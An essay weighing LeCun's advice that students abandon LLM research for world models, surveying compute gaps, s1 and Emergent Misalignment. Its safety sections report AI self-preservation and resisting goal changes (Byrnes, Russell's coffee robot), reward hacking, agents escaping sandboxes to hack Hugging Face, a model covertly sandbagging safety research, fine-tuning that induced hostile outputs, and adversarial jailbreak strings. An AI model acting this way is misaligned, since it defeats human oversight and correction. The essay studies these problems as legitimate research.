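LeWorldModel shows that a small group can do publishable research on world models with modest equipment. The basic method is also unsettled enough for outsiders to change it. Das and Chaudhari, of the University of Pennsylvania, proposed a replacement for SIGReg about a year after LeJEPA introduced it.

But the field is getting crowded. LeCun's AMI Labs raised its $1 billion in March 2026. Meta, Nvidia, Google DeepMind and World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, have all built world models. World Labs says that Atlas improves with more training compute and expects this to continue. JEPAs also benefit from scale. Assran and colleagues raised average accuracy on video and image tests by four percentage points with more data, a larger model, longer training and higher resolution. If scale becomes decisive, LeCun's argument that students have nothing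 to bring to LLMs will apply to world models too.

Secrecy could add to the problem. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says AMI Labs is in a "research and building phase" and will not discuss its product plans. Companies normally keep such plans secret and can still publish research, but students would lose much if the secrecy extended to methods.

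One student's career shows both the appeal of LeCun's advice and the pull of industry. O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* that Louis Castricato had studied LLMs for more than seven years when he decided that "we basically have passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research". He left Brown University to work on world models and founded a company, Overworld.

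Students currently have more room to contribute to world models than LeCun saw for them in LLMs, mainly at small scale and on basic questions such as collapse and long-range planning. That may not last until a student starting a PhD in 2026 graduates.

### Would objective-driven AI be safer?

LeCun also argues that his design is safer. He calls LLMs "intrinsically unsafe", because training can make harmful output less likely but nothing in the model rules it out. He told Fridman that fine-tuning might cover 80% of the questions people ask, leaving an enormous number of prompts uncovered. He has since extended the criticism to agents, saying in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) that almost none of them can predict the results of their actions, which "might be dangerous".

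An objective-driven system, by contrast, would have limits built into its planner that no prompt could override. If the robot on the line had to stay at 0 or above, the planner would reject every sequence that began with −1 before the robot moved.

However, the limit applies to the state that the world model predicts, which may differ from what happens. It can also cover only what the representation contains. In the cube task, LeWorldModel's representations hold little information about the cube's orientation, so a rule against turning the cube over would be hard to enforce.

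Writing the limits is harder still, because "do not harm anyone" can't be specified as easily as "stay at 0 or above." The 2022 paper puts the system's basic drives in a fixed part of the cost module, called the intrinsic cost. It suggests drives such as pain, hunger and curiosity, and social ones such as pleasure at the joy of people nearby.

Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that some of these drives work against human control. A machine driven to avoid hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. Removing hunger from the list would not solve the problem, because almost any goal gives a capable planner reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and prevent people from changing its goals.

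Byrnes also doubts that the social drives would work. Since the paper does not explain how to build them, he imagines people scoring video frames for signs of joy and praise, and a network learning to imitate the scores. A machine could then get the highest score by keeping people on a heroin drip while they thanked it. The planner makes this worse because it searches for whatever scores highest, including cases the network scores wrongly. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to the architecture that might address these problems.

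LeCun had already debated the issue in 2019 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, even without an instinct for self-preservation or dominance, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun replied that nobody competent would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that designers could add new terms to the objective when unforeseen behaviour appeared.

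That reply fits awkwardly with LeCun's 2022 paper, where he says the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and outside modification so that the system's behaviour cannot drift. Engineers could still revise it between versions, but by Byrnes's argument, a capable system would have a reason to resist.

LeCun expects people to refine the guardrails step by step. On the Fridman podcast, he compared this to the development of jet engines, which became extremely reliable through decades of improvement, without anyone first discovering a general principle of engine safety. The comparison is reasonable for systems as weak as today's world models, whose failures are easy to see and fix. It is less convincing for a system that can plan well enough to hide its failures, which a jet engine cannot do.

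In October 2026, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents of AI agents going rogue, including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). He blamed the companies for building leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents. But Russell's coffee robot also goes wrong by doing exactly what it was asked, past a limit that people had built badly.

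## Can students still do useful research on LLMs?

LeCun's other reason, that students have nothing to contribute to LLMs, is nearly true of training a model that competes with the best, which takes more money and hardware than a university group can expect to have. But most research on LLMs starts from a model that someone else has trained. A student can examine how it works, look for ways it misbehaves or fine-tune it for a new purpose, all for a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

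### The companies' lead

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6%), while universities made one on their own and five jointly with companies. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so the count shows who builds leading models but is weak evidence of who does useful research.

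The index's 2025 edition estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million to train. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic researchers about their computing resources. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at three out of five or lower, and only one in ten had access to H100s, then Nvidia's standard GPU for training large models. The paper also found that four GPUs could train a language model with a billion parameters in 18 days. A model of that size is useful for experiments, but it is hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

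The companies' researchers also get far more help from AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August, according to a September report with the same main title. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes the same trend. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a student would. A student who follows LeCun's advice would still be at this disadvantage, because AI agents can write code for world-model experiments too.

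### Access to good models

Outsiders can download models that are only a few months behind the best public ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January at four months. The true gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Any of these gaps would discourage someone trying to beat the companies, but they matter much less for studying how LLMs work.

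Running the model is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 3 terabytes, so just loading them requires 38 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Shared facilities help with models somewhat smaller than that. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman et al., 2024) describes two. NNsight is a software library that lets researchers read or change a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service led from Northeastern University, hosts large open-weight models on shared GPUs and runs researchers' NNsight code on them. Its models have included Llama 3.1 405B, so a student with a laptop can experiment on the internals of a model too large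 for their department to host.

### Reasoning from 1,000 examples

OpenAI did not publish how it got its reasoning model o1 to do better by working longer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get the same effect. The team came from Stanford, the University of Washington, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the startup Contextual AI, and included Fei-Fei Li of World Labs.

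"s1: Simple test-time scaling" gathered 59,029 questions, many of them mathematical, and used Google's Gemini to generate reasoning for each. It then cut the set to 1,000, mostly by dropping questions that existing models could solve and choosing from the rest across many subjects. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours.

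They also found a way to make the model reason for longer. When it was about to stop, their software blocked the marker that ends its reasoning and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it went through the letters again and found three.

| Model | Examples used to teach reasoning | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH500 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) |
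|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Not disclosed | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI o1 | Not disclosed | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, s1-32B solved 17 and the original Qwen model solved eight. The "Wait" technique accounts for two of the 17, and its benefit levels off after about six uses. The benefit may also not extend far beyond reasoning problems. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models, some of them with repeated "Waits", and reached the conclusion in its title.

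Gemini's answers were correct for only 53.6% of the 1,000 examples, so the model can hardly have learned its mathematics from them. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes the s1 experiments, concludes that the ability was already latent in the pretrained model. Most of the result therefore came from Alibaba's pretraining, while Google's model supplied the reasoning to imitate. OpenAI's o1 still scored higher on every test, but the group gave everyone a cheap, public recipe for something that OpenAI had kept to itself.

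### Harmful behaviour from insecure code

Outsiders are better placed in safety research, because finding a fault in a model takes far less computing than building the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests and answers, where each answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers came from University College London, Warsaw University of Technology, the small Berkeley non-profit Truthful AI and several other institutions, none of them a large AI company.

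They also ran controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open-weight models in which training on the educational version still produced more misalignment than the original model showed.

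In a larger replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised deception by 23.1 percentage points. But when they tested 12 open-weight models twice each, only two showed it consistently, and those had 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. A student who had only small models might never have seen the effect, which is a different problem from the usual worry that small-model findings won't hold in large models. Betley and colleagues could study GPT-4o because OpenAI sold access to fine-tuning, and a company can withdraw that access at any time.

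Within four months, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which traced the behaviour to patterns in the model's activations, including one associated with toxic characters. So a mostly academic and non-profit group had made a finding that a leading company then investigated itself.

### Board games and orbits

Students can also test LeCun's scientific premise, that learning to predict tokens does not give a system a model of the world. The best-known experiments use networks small enough for a university to train from scratch. These networks share an LLM's basic design but learn from sequences other than text.

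Li, Hopkins and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern published *Emergent World Representations* in 2022. They trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from 20 million games of Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip their opponent's. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, yet the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

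To find out whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, the researchers used probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict the state of each square from the model's activations. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when they probed an untrained network. Because a probe might compute the board's state itself, the researchers also edited the activations to make a square appear changed. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have led to it. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to choose moves.

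Vafa, Chang and colleagues at Harvard and MIT got a very different result from physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did so very accurately. In Newtonian mechanics, those paths follow from a single law:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The force F between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them, while G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The researchers fine-tuned the network to predict forces and then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The formula was nothing like Newton's, and it changed when they used a different set of solar systems. Kepler used ellipses to predict orbits without knowing about gravity, and the network had apparently learned its own shortcuts for predicting them.

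Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal next moves as the real one. This is compatible with the Othello-GPT result, since a network can represent enough of the board to choose moves and still not rely on the whole board when it learns a new task.

These experiments support a weaker version of LeCun's premise. Predicting a sequence can produce a usable model of a small world, so he can't rule it out in principle. But Othello is an easy case by his own account, because it has a finite set of moves and no irrelevant detail. The planets move through continuous space, where he expects token prediction to struggle, and the network learned their paths but not the law that governs them. Vafa and colleagues did not test a JEPA, so their result doesn't show that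 his alternative would do better, but a student could run that comparison.

### The case for outside safety and interpretability research

In 2024, VentureBeat collected unnamed X users' objections to LeCun's advice. Some researchers have since made a fuller case for studying LLMs, though not in response to him.

Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, bases his case on harm that has already happened. He describes a lawsuit by two parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself, and mentions seven more suits with similar claims. He also discusses agents that delete a company's database by mistake and models that flatter their users. These problems need attention whether or not LLMs ever reach human-level intelligence. Carlini works at Anthropic and discloses that he stands to gain financially if LLMs succeed. A university researcher has less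 at stake in a particular company's product, which is one reason to want some of this work done outside AI companies.

Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, defends interpretability research against sceptics who think large neural networks are too complex to explain. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he replies that neural networks are deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. To those who say the field never improves anything, he points to induction heads, parts of an LLM that spot a repeated pattern and continue it. Their discovery helped researchers design H3 and BASED, which process text differently from standard LLMs. Both are still language models, but they show that analysing the current design can help people build a new one.

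Potts is much less confident about safety, where he says he still has no success story. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely first on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to fail eventually. For a student who wants to make models safer soon, this favours experiments like *Emergent Misalignment* over studies of activations.

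### What outsiders cannot see

Researchers can download a model's parameters and still not know how it was trained. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without training code and made that code open source for only four. Training data is often secret too, and without it researchers may be unable to tell whether a model derived an answer or repeated one it was trained on.

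Ai2's Olmo models are an exception because the institute publishes their data and code, but a student who wants a fully open model still has to accept a weaker one. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think 32B as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has about 90 times as many parameters. However, Olmo 3 scored well below Grok 4 on the 2025 AIME, the only test for which Stanford HAI gives figures (78.1% versus 92.7%).

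Some behaviour appears only where outsiders have no access. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly underperformed on some safety research. OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem, which grew during training that nobody outside the company could observe.

### If something replaces LLMs

LeCun expects LLMs to be largely obsolete by June 2031, about when a student starting a PhD in 2026 would finish. If he is right, a thesis on LLMs' particular weaknesses could be out of date by the time it is submitted.

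This happened in Carlini's own career. He spent most of a decade on adversarial examples, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole, for example. He now says people didn't have to worry much about this specific problem, but he doesn't regret the work, and some of it carried over to LLMs. In 2023 he and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They adapted the kind of search used to find those image changes, and found strings of text that made LLMs ignore their safeguards.

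Researchers already use some interpretability methods on the kind of model LeCun recommends. Maes and colleagues used probes, the technique behind the Othello-GPT result, to check what LeWorldModel's representations contained. Other methods would not transfer. For instance, safety researchers can read the working that an LLM writes before it answers, but a JEPA predicts lists of numbers and produces no such text. A student worried about obsolescence could choose methods that apply to any neural network and use LLMs as the test case. Carlini thinks most of the harms he discusses would remain even if another kind of AI replaced LLMs.

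### How far the two sides disagree

LeCun's advice was only for students who want to build new systems, so it doesn't conflict with studies like *Emergent Misalignment*. But his stated reason, that there is "nothing you can bring", is wrong about safety and interpretability research, and too strong even for capability research like s1.

LeCun would rather replace LLMs with objective-driven systems than try to make LLMs safe. A safety researcher can agree with him about the limits of fine-tuning and still choose to work on LLMs, because people already use them and nobody has built the replacement yet.
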